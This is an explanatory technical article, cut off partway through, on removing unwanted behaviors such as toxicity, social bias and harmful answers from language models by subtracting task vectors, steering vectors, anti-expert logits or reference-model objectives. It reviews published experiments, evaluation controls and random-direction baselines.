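# Subtracting unwanted behaviors from language models: task vectors, activation steering, contrastive decoding and reference models

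## What does it mean to subtract a behavior from a model?

Subtracting a behavior means using arithmetic to change what a language model does. Engineers compare a version of the model, or of its internal state, that shows an unwanted behavior such as toxic language with a version that doesn't. They take the numerical difference between the two and subtract some multiple of it from the model they want to use. In the four main forms of the technique, they subtract from the model's stored weights, its internal activations, its predictions of the next word, or the objective that guides its training.

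### The parts of a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are learned during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Training on a large, general body of text gives a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it usually changes the weights only a little. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as freezing a weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter ($B$ and $A$ together) has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$.

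Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Since the layers already work by addition, we can easily add or subtract another vector during the computation.

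After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

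Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 16 on some text means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They run an edited model over ordinary human text to check whether it still predicts language well, or run a second model over the edited model's output as a rough gauge of fluency. Lower is better in both cases.

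### "With" minus "without"

The common pattern fits on one line:

$$\text{new} = \text{old} - \text{strength} \times (\text{with} - \text{without})$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) subtracts weights. It fine-tunes GPT-2 on toxic comments, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a task vector, and then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the original model. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) works on activations. It averages the difference in the residual stream between examples with and without a trait, which gives a steering vector to add or subtract while the model generates text. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) works on logits. It runs a toxic model (the anti-expert) and a non-toxic one beside the main model, and subtracts the difference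 between the toxic and non-toxic models' logits from the main model's. Because softmax exponentiates logits, subtracting them amounts to dividing probabilities, so a token's probability falls in proportion to how much more the toxic model favors it than the non-toxic one does.

The training objective fits the pattern less closely. It usually takes an answer's log-probability under the model being trained and subtracts the answer's log-probability under a fixed reference model. The reference is normally the model as it was before training, so the difference measures only what training has changed. Methods that learn from pairs of answers also subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score.

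The first two forms are close relatives. Xu and colleagues write both as changes to a single layer, which multiplies its input $h$ by $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning and LoRA change $W$ (full fine-tuning can also change $b$), while a steering vector changes only $b$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) likewise treats an activation shift as a rank-1 LoRA update, confined to a single direction. In practice, the effect of $\Delta W$ depends on the input, whereas a plain steering vector shifts the activations at every token in the same way, whether or not the unwanted behavior was about to occur.

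The methods differ in speed. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports answer times for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The plain model took 8.62 seconds per answer. ROSE, which runs the same model again under a prompt designed to elicit bad behavior and subtracts those logits, took 19.31 seconds. Two steering vectors took 8.00 and 10.77 seconds. The slower one led to longer answers, and both took about 0.027 seconds per token, the same as the plain model.

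| Where the subtraction acts | What it needs beforehand | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A task vector: fine-tune a copy on the unwanted behavior, then subtract the starting weights | None |
| Activations | A steering vector: run contrasting examples through the model, under five minutes on one GPU for Panickssery and colleagues | One vector addition per token, with almost no slowdown |
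| Logits | An anti-expert, often with a matching "good" model. For GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues spent 1 h 37 min fine-tuning the toxic model and 14 h 35 min on the non-toxic one. A prompt can replace the fine-tuning | One or two extra model runs for every token: roughly 2 to 3.5 times the original time |
| Training objective | A reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model | None once training ends. During training, the reference model's log-probabilities for each answer |

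### What else the difference contains

All four forms assume that the difference contains the unwanted behavior and little else. Toxic comments are a good example of how this assumption can fail.

Suppose someone fine-tunes GPT-2 on toxic online comments. The model learns to produce insults, but it also learns to write like an online comment section, in short, informal, argumentative text about whatever the commenters were arguing over. The difference between the fine-tuned model and the original includes all of these changes, so subtracting it pushes the model away from all of them.

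Liu and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning their second model on non-toxic comments from the same dataset. Both models then learn the style of the comments, so the subtraction mostly cancels it. They also tried an unmatched version, with GPT-2 itself in place of the non-toxic model. GPT-2's own output had a perplexity of 25.5. Subtracting the matched difference raised this to 32.4, and subtracting the unmatched one raised it to 52.0. The unmatched version also reduced toxicity less. Plain GPT-2 had a 52% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, which fell to 19% with the unmatched difference and 13% with the matched one.

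Even the matched pair probably differs in more than toxicity. The non-toxic model trained on almost nine times as many comments, so the two may differ in general skill. The labels may also be biased. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity. If the human labels have the same bias, subtracting toxicity would steer the model away from mentioning those groups. A model can also pick up the topic of its training data. When the same team fine-tuned models on positive and negative film reviews, each model used alone tended to turn every text toward movies.

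An obvious remedy is to make the two sides as alike as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter, so that the rest of the question would cancel. But the letter itself is then part of the difference. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested how much this can matter on NormBank, a dataset of social norms. They built steering vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed the key so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The vectors still moved the model's scores toward the old letters (by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale) and slightly away from the intended meaning (by 0.33). A component holding only 15.4% of the vector's squared length carried 96.3% of the letter effect, so even a small unintended difference between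 the two sides can matter. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which contains moral judgments, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

### Four tests

A drop in the unwanted behavior is weak evidence by itself that a subtraction worked, because a model that outputs nonsense is also non-toxic. Ilharco and colleagues produced such a model with their gradient ascent baseline, which trains a model to get worse at predicting toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.0%, compared with 0.8% when they subtracted a task vector. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, while guessing evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would give about 50,000. The toxicity classifier's average score for the model's output also rose, from 0.06 to 0.45, even though no output counted as toxic, so a classifier's scores for gibberish don't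 mean much in either direction.

A subtraction therefore succeeds only if the model shows the unwanted behavior less often, control measurements stay about the same, the text stays coherent, and the behavior does not return.

Controls are the abilities that should stay unchanged, and a result about them covers only the abilities measured. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a set margin. At the 3-point margin, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the protected three, still fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The mathematics figure is noisy, since it rests on 64 questions per model and only 14 of 56 settings showed a clear drop individually, but the protected benchmarks did not reveal the decline.

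Coherence means that the output is fluent, on topic and free of repetition. It needs its own test because the controls are often multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a sentence. Xu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which is positive in sentiment but useless as a review. Si and colleagues found a real case of lost coherence when they applied a steering vector against sycophancy to a Mistral model. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 67.5% to 79%, which looks like a gain in safety, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, stayed at 0.556. But the score for open-ended conversation fell from 8.18 to 1.74. MMLU scores were identical to three decimals on three of the four models in the study, for two different vectors, which suggests that the steering was barely active during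 that test.

The last test is whether the behavior has been suppressed or removed. A suppressed behavior no longer shows in ordinary tests but can easily return, for example after further fine-tuning or under an unfamiliar kind of prompt, whereas a removed behavior cannot return. Steering vectors and anti-experts leave the weights unchanged, so the behavior returns when the subtraction is switched off. Changes to the weights, whether by arithmetic or by training, persist, but they may only mask the old tendency. Ilharco and colleagues, for instance, measured toxicity and perplexity after the edit but did not retrain the model to see whether the toxicity came back. Even then, no finite number of failed attempts to bring a behavior back can prove that it has been removed.

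### Why compare with a random direction?

Any large enough change to a model's weights or activations will alter its behavior. To test whether the specific difference being subtracted matters, researchers replace it with a random direction of the same size and repeat the measurement. If toxicity falls just as much, the examples with and without toxicity used to find the difference contributed nothing to the reduction.

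For GPT-2, a random vector of matching size changed neither toxicity (4.8%) nor perplexity (16.4). Random vectors can also help separate damage caused by the size of a change from damage caused by its direction. In an experiment with an image classifier, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors for eight recognition tasks, one at a time. Average accuracy on the targets fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on the control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of equal size also lowered accuracy on the control task to 72.9%, but left average accuracy on the targets at 60.9%. So any change that large would apparently cause the small loss on the control task, while the big loss on the targets came from the direction of the task vectors.

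Removing a random direction would be a poor comparison if it had no effect, but in at least one experiment it did have one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports removing either a fitted direction or a random one from a model's activations at all 80 layers. In the first set of 50 test items, removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 texts, yet the behavior under study still appeared 19 times, compared with 21 with no intervention. Removing the fitted direction reduced it to 9.

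Random directions work as a neutral baseline because they are nearly perpendicular to the behavior's direction and so contain almost none of the behavior. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions, which gives 0.014. This matches the spread that Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured for that model in *SteerCheck*.

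Vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts, because its predictions are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled every direction until it shifted the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The real vector, built to counter sycophancy, moved its target score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did. But one in twenty random directions moved the score by at least 2.35, over half as far, so a single random draw is a weak comparison. Raj used 20 random draws for each of 109 steering settings. The real directions shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random directions shifted it by close to zero, whether matched for length or for disruption.

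Some researchers prefer a comparison that looks stricter, in which they keep the same example pairs, swap the "with" and "without" labels at random, and rebuild the vector. Raj's shuffled vectors also stayed near zero on average. But a shuffled vector is sometimes a near copy of the real one. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four out of 320 that beat it all had cosines above 0.8.

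If a difference vector has a larger effect than a random vector, the content of the difference matters, but it may not be the intended content. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, vectors that followed answer letters had a large effect even after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

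## How does subtracting a task vector remove a behavior?

A task vector comes from a copy of the model that engineers have fine-tuned to show more of the unwanted behavior. If the original weights are $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and the copy's are $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, the task vector is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Subtracting it at strength $s$, an operation called negation, gives the new weights:

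$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - s\,\tau$$

### Extrapolating past the original model

The original and fine-tuned weights lie on a straight line. Moving from the original toward the fine-tuned model makes the behavior more frequent. Negation moves from the original in the opposite direction, and at a strength of 1 it ends as far from the original as the fine-tuned model is. This is extrapolation, because the new point isn't between the two known models. Training never produced a model at that point, so we can only find out how well negation works by testing it.

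Ilharco and colleagues had some reason to expect subtraction to work. Earlier research had found that performance on the fine-tuning task rises steadily along the line from the original model's weights to the fine-tuned model's, while accuracy on unrelated tasks can stay about level. If that pattern continues in the opposite direction from the original model, subtracting the task vector should lower performance on the target task and leave accuracy on unrelated tasks about the same.

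A toy model with two weights shows what can go right and wrong. One weight makes insults more likely, the other keeps sentences grammatical, and both start at 1. Fine-tuning on insulting text moves them from (1, 1) to (3, 1.5), so the task vector is (2, 0.5). Subtracting half of it gives

$$(1,\ 1) - 0.5 \times (2,\ 0.5) = (0,\ 0.75)$$

The insult weight is now zero and the behavior is gone. The grammar weight has lost a quarter of its value because fine-tuning changed it too. Subtracting the whole vector instead gives (−1, 0.5). The grammar weight has lost half its value, and the insult weight is negative, so this model would avoid insults even where a neutral model would include one, such as when quoting somebody.

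In the toy model, a strength of 0.5 is right for the insults. Real models have billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a behavior, so researchers can't work out the right strength from the task vector. They try a range of strengths and measure the results.

### Image classifiers and GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on CLIP, a family of models that classify pictures by matching them with short text descriptions. They targeted eight recognition tasks, including car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and used ImageNet, a general test of object recognition with 1,000 classes, as the control. For each target, they fine-tuned CLIP for 2,000 steps, subtracted the task vector at strengths from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05, and kept the largest strength at which the model retained at least 95% of its original accuracy on the control.

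For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset that were rated above 0.8 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the task vector at the largest strength that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the original model's. Finally, they generated 1,000 texts from a provocative opening phrase and scored them with a toxicity classifier.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14: mean target accuracy | CLIP ViT-L/14: ImageNet accuracy | GPT-2 Large: toxic outputs | GPT-2 Large: perplexity on Wikipedia text |
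|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | – | – | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The losses on the controls were small by design, because Ilharco and colleagues ruled out in advance any strength that reduced ImageNet accuracy by more than 5% or raised perplexity by more than half a point. Their finding is how far the targets fell within those limits.

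Results on individual tasks also varied widely around the averages. On ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model in the study, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while accuracy on SUN397, a set of scenes such as churches and towers, fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. A model that couldn't tell the ten digits apart would score about 10%. The edited model scored well below that, which is only possible if its computation still distinguishes the digits to some extent. Like the toy model at full strength, it has overshot. On this task, the effect looks more like a reversal than the forgetting that Ilharco and colleagues describe.

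On GPT-2 Large, negation left 8 toxic texts per thousand. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 18 and raised perplexity slightly more. This difference suggests that negation works better, but it is hardly conclusive at this sample size. Negation reduced toxicity less in smaller models. GPT-2 Medium went from 43 toxic texts to 18, and GPT-2 Small went from 37 to 25. A random vector also brought GPT-2 Small down to 32, and sampling noise could easily explain the difference of 7 between the two methods. Negation also had less effect on smaller CLIP models. On the smallest, ViT-B/32, mean target accuracy fell from 48.3% to 24.0%, about half as large a drop as on ViT-L/14.

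### Was gradient ascent a fair comparison?

Gradient ascent, seemingly the most direct way to remove a behavior, reverses ordinary fine-tuning by raising the loss on the unwanted examples. For one example the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This can't go below zero, but it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. On ViT-B/32 it left ImageNet accuracy at 0.25%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Negation avoids this problem by fine-tuning on the unwanted examples in the ordinary way, which converges, and then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model.

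The comparison in the table is still biased toward negation, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of the task vector but used the gradient ascent model as it stood at the end of training. In an appendix they tuned gradient ascent too, by moving the original CLIP model only part of the way toward the gradient ascent model, and got better trade-offs between target and control than with negation. Gradient ascent had apparently moved the model in a good direction, but much too far.

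Ilharco and colleagues recommend this scaled-back gradient ascent when a model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly, because negation works less well in that case. They found that subtraction removed more accuracy on tasks where fine-tuning had added more. With ViT-L/14, fine-tuning added 39 points on photographs of house numbers and subtraction removed 52, while on SUN397 the figures were 14 and 18. When a model is already good at a task, fine-tuning improves it little, so the task vector contains less of the behavior.

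This is awkward for alignment because the behaviors most in need of removal are often the ones a model already shows all the time. GPT-2 was an easy case because it produced toxic text only 4.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 57% after, so the task vector captured a large increase in toxicity.

### Why do the controls survive?

A network's weights work together, so it is not obvious that subtracting billions of small changes from them can remove one ability and leave the others intact. Researchers have offered three explanations for why this works, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for toxicity or bias.

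#### Task vectors are nearly perpendicular

Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of their image tasks and found that most were close to perpendicular. The exceptions were vectors for related tasks. Those for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, pointed in somewhat similar directions, as did those for two satellite datasets. The researchers speculated that perpendicular vectors interfere little with each other, so adding or subtracting one leaves the rest intact.

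Two perpendicular changes to the weights can still interact inside the network, because a model's output doesn't depend on its weights in a simple, linear way. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence that two task vectors don't interfere.

#### Each vector affects only its own inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, argued that the property that matters is what they call weight disentanglement. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $D$ for the set of inputs that belong to the target task. For a single subtraction, weight disentanglement requires that

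$$f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} - s\,\tau) = f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside } D$$

Subtracting the traffic-sign vector may change what the model does with pictures of traffic signs but must not change what it does with anything else. With several task vectors, the output on each task's inputs must depend only on that task's vector.

To measure how nearly CLIP meets this condition, they applied two task vectors together and counted how often the model's answers differed from those it gave with only the relevant vector. The answers rarely differed while the multipliers were small, but differed much more often once both exceeded 1. Multiplying a vector by a larger number doesn't change its direction, so the angle between the two vectors can't fully explain the increase. Distance from the original weights also matters.

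Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested a simpler idea, that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly:

$$f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau) \approx f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The right-hand side is the network's tangent approximation, hence the "tangent space" in the title. If the approximation were accurate, it would explain negation, because subtracting $\tau$ would remove exactly what adding it contributes. But putting ordinary task vectors into the approximation gave much lower accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks than the real fine-tuned models achieved. CLIP's fine-tuning therefore relies on nonlinear effects, and linearity can't explain why task arithmetic works on it.

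Oddly, subtraction lowered target accuracy more in the linear approximation than in the real network. With ordinary task vectors and the same 95% rule for the control, mean target accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from 48.4% to 24.0% in the real network and to 14.8% in the linear approximation. Fine-tuning the linear approximation directly and subtracting the resulting vector lowered it to 10.9%, with ImageNet accuracy at 60.8%, nearly the same as with ordinary negation (60.7%). On ViT-L/14, this method lowered target accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary negation, with no difference on the control. However, it requires running the linearized model from then on, which takes somewhat more compute than running the original.

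Weight disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialized networks on the eight tasks. The fine-tuned ViT-B/32 networks averaged 48.5% accuracy when tested separately, but adding all eight task vectors to the random starting weights gave 5.5%, against 5.3% before any training. This test used addition, but subtraction requires the same condition on the weights. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) names a second possible source, the way the task vectors are constructed, so better training of the fine-tuned copy might improve disentanglement.

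The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that different tasks have different inputs. This is reasonable for traffic signs and textures, since the two datasets share no pictures. It is a poor fit for toxicity because the same opening words can lead to a toxic or a harmless continuation, so the inputs for the target and the control overlap almost completely. Weight disentanglement therefore explains the CLIP results much better than the GPT-2 results. It also doesn't explain why performance on the target gets worse, because the definition only restricts what happens outside $D$.

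#### The tasks depend on different patterns

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved results for a transformer without using the linear approximation. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a characteristic vector $\mu$. Some tokens in an input equal $\mu$, some equal $-\mu$, and the rest are irrelevant. The label depends on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ is more common.

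Two tasks can then be related in three ways, depending on the number $\alpha = \mu_1 \cdot \mu_2$. If $\alpha$ is zero the tasks are irrelevant to each other, if it is positive they are aligned, and if it is negative they are contradictory. Li and colleagues considered a model that adds the vector of a wanted task and subtracts a multiple of the vector of an unwanted one:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_{\text{wanted}} - s\,\tau_{\text{unwanted}}$$

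For irrelevant tasks, they proved that the model fails at the unwanted task for any strength $s \geq 0$, while its error on the wanted task grows by at most $s\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. For contradictory tasks, subtraction also works up to a limited strength. For aligned tasks, their guarantee does not cover subtraction.

In the proof, fine-tuning makes attention focus on tokens that carry the task's pattern and turns a sizable share of the neurons toward $\mu$ or $-\mu$. If the patterns of two tasks are perpendicular, neurons tuned to one barely respond to the other, so subtracting the changes from one task does little harm to the other.

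Li and colleagues call the result "unlearning", but $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ in their proof consists of random weights, so the model has never learned the unwanted task. For irrelevant tasks, the guarantee already holds at $s = 0$, where nothing is subtracted. The theorem is good evidence that subtraction spares an unrelated ability, but it doesn't show that subtraction can delete a behavior that was in the model from the start.

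Their experiments show more clearly what happens when tasks overlap. They trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digits colored red or green, and varied how color correlated with parity in two datasets. When the two tasks were irrelevant to each other, subtracting at a strength of 0.6 left accuracy at 95.0% on the wanted task and 50.3%, about chance, on the unwanted one. When the tasks were aligned, the best strength was zero, because every subtraction that hurt the unwanted task also hurt the wanted one.

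A test on the language model Phi-1.5 is closer to practical use because the model had already learned the unwanted material. Li and colleagues trained it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book at a strength of 1. They scored how closely the model's text matched each original. The score fell by 37% for the target book, 35% for the other Harry Potter book and 15% even for *Pride and Prejudice*, a novel from another century. Subtraction affected the two books by the same author almost equally, and a behavior that shares most of its content with a useful ability will probably be just as hard to subtract on its own.

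### Social bias

Social bias is harder to remove than toxicity because a biased sentence can contain no offensive words. In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried negation on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 14,872 biased sentences. About 4,200 were stereotypes about race, profession, gender or religion, and the rest were online comments containing identity attacks or sexually explicit remarks.

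The bias scores come from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other doesn't. The score is the share of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model should score 0.5. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.6 lowered Llama 2's score from 0.667 to 0.588, removing almost half of its excess over 0.5. The largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, went from 0.681 to 0.636, losing a quarter of its excess. Scores also improved for kinds of bias missing from the fine-tuning data, such as nationality, so the vector seems to have captured more than the particular stereotypes in that data.

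A model that chose between sentences at random would also score 0.5, so a lower bias score could be a sign of damage. This is unlikely for Llama 2 at a strength of 0.6. Its perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 62.0% to 61.8%. Its commonsense reasoning score fell a little more, from 59.2% to 57.1%. Full strength reduced bias further, but commonsense reasoning fell to 52.4% and TriviaQA to 57.3%. In one example, the full-strength model drifted off topic into incoherent text after a prompt about Sikhs.

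Dige and colleagues compared negation with a method that calculates which groups of weights matter most for choosing a stereotyped answer and changes only those. This method did more damage than negation. On Llama 2, it lowered the bias score less, to 0.613, and the TriviaQA score fell to 49.0%. On the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, it reached a lower bias score than negation (0.565 against 0.606) but raised perplexity from 14.3 to 17.1, while negation raised it to 14.6. Dige and colleagues suspect that the training signal explains the difference. The other method lowers the probability of a single answer token, whereas a task vector comes from ordinary next-word training on whole sentences, which keeps the fine-tuned model fluent.

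### Harmful answers

Plain negation worked much less well against harmful answers. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on harmful questions with harmful answers and subtracted the resulting vector at a strength of 1. GPT-4 judged whether the edited models' answers were harmful. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of harmful answers fell from 57% to 35% on questions from the fine-tuning data and from 55% to 39% on new ones, but the perplexity of its answers to normal questions rose from 19.8 to 72.2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the share of harmful answers fell similarly, from 55.5% to 37%, but perplexity rose only from 19.5 to 26.4.

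Their remedy, SKU, still trains the fine-tuned copy on harmful answers before subtracting it, but adds two objectives. The first trains the copy to give harmful answers that belong to other questions, so that the vector covers harmful content more broadly than particular pairs of questions and answers. The second pushes the copy's answers to normal questions away from those of the original model. This deliberately makes the copy worse at normal questions, in the hope that subtraction will protect the original model's ability to answer them.

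| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harmful answers, questions in the training data | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity of answers to normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Plain negation | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU without the mismatched answers | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the push on normal questions | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |
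| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 |

Most of SKU's improvement over plain negation comes from the mismatched pairs, which by themselves cut the rate of harmful answers to the training questions from 35% to 5.5%. The push on normal questions mainly keeps perplexity down. So fine-tuning the copy only on the unwanted behavior doesn't necessarily produce the best vector to subtract.

SKU is probably less gentle than it looks from the perplexity figures. Liu, Dou and colleagues also used BLEURT, an automatic similarity score, to compare the edited models' answers to normal questions with the original model's. Higher scores mean more similar answers. The original Llama 2 scored 0.85, plain negation −1.34 and SKU −1.21, so by this measure SKU changed the normal answers almost as much as plain negation did. The answers may still have been good, but fluency alone doesn't establish that. Liu,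 Dou and colleagues also left open whether the harmful answers would return under adversarial prompts.

### Combining several fine-tuned models

SKU changes how engineers train the copy, while *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) keeps the training as it is and filters the vector afterward. It addresses the problem that the result of negation depends heavily on fine-tuning choices such as the learning rate. Different choices moved CLIP's accuracy on the target by up to 15 percentage points. Engineers usually respond by fine-tuning many copies, testing them all and keeping the best.

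Kim and colleagues used all the copies instead. They fine-tuned 10 to 30 models on the same target with different settings. For each weight, they kept the average change if the weight had moved in the same direction in every copy, and set the change to zero otherwise. The reasoning is that all the copies were trained on the same target data, so changes in a shared direction probably come from the target, and changes in conflicting directions probably come from the settings.

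The copies agreed on few weights, but on far more than expected by chance. If the weights of ten copies moved at random, the copies would agree on about one weight in 500. For a vector built from the car dataset, ten copies agreed on 15% of the weights, and thirty copies still agreed on about 10%. The final subtraction therefore leaves about 90% of the model's weights unchanged.

Filtering helped slightly. On ViT-B/32, mean target accuracy was 23.6% after subtracting the best single task vector and 20.8% after subtracting the filtered vector, with ImageNet accuracy around 60% in both cases. Fine-tuning in the tangent space lowered target accuracy much more. In Kim and colleagues' own runs, it reduced target accuracy to 8.9% with the best single vector and 8.0% with the filtered one.

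Kim and colleagues also added the vectors to the model instead of subtracting them, which shows what else each vector contains. The best single vector for cars raised accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 86.6% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 52.7%. The filtered vector raised accuracy on cars to 87.1% and cut ImageNet accuracy only to 61.7%, so it contained as much of the target and much less of everything else.

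In the other, they subtracted only the changes that the filter throws away. Accuracy on cars still fell from 59.6% to 40.2%, while subtracting the changes that all the copies agreed on lowered it to 27.4%. Much of the target evidently lies in weights where the copies disagree, so the filter only roughly separates target from noise.

Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tried to make it forget a random tenth of its training images. This test had an unusually good standard for removal, because they could train a fresh model without those images and compare the two. The fresh model classified 94.8% of those images correctly, because it had learned the same classes from the other pictures. Successful removal here means matching that figure, so pushing accuracy toward zero would be a failure.

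The filtered vector differed from the fresh model by an average of 1.07 points across four measures, and the best single task vector by 1.62. The single vector was closer to the fresh model on the forgotten images, where it scored 94.9% and the filtered vector scored 96.6%. The filtered vector was closer on the remaining images, on new images, and on a test of whether an outsider can tell which images were in the training data.

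## What else breaks when weights are subtracted, and does the behavior return?

The controls in the image and GPT-2 experiments measured single predictions, such as the label of a picture or the next word of a Wikipedia article. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested negation on robot policies, which have to get many predictions right in a row. Each policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and outputs the next movement of a robot arm. The main policy has about 1.4 billion parameters and contains a small language model. All the tests ran in simulation.

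### Why run whole tasks?

The next camera image depends on where the arm moves. A small error leaves the robot in a position slightly unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Even if errors were independent, a policy with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps would finish only 37% of its tasks, although it would score 99% on a test of single steps.

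Wang and colleagues found a case where the single-step measure misjudged which of two edits to the same policy did more damage. One edit subtracted the task vector for opening a drawer, and the other added two task vectors. The addition raised the loss on recorded demonstrations by 0.05, and the subtraction raised it by 0.09. But in whole runs, the addition reduced a control skill's success rate to 0%, while the subtraction left it at 90%.

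Perplexity on Wikipedia text also measures only one prediction at a time. The model predicts each word of an article that a human has already written, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Ilharco and colleagues kept GPT-2's perplexity within half a point, which shows that its individual predictions stayed about as accurate on average but is weaker evidence about long texts that the model writes itself.

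### Ten skills, three outcomes

The main experiment used the ten skills of LIBERO-Goal, a robot benchmark. For each skill, Wang and colleagues made a task vector by fine-tuning a copy of a base model on that skill alone. They then subtracted this vector from a different model, a multitask policy that already succeeded at all ten skills 95% to 100% of the time:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{multitask}} - s\,(\theta_{\text{skill}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

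Each edited policy had one skill subtracted and was run 20 times on each of the ten skills, with the other nine as controls. This is a harder test than removing toxicity from GPT-2, because the policy had fully learned the behavior to be removed.

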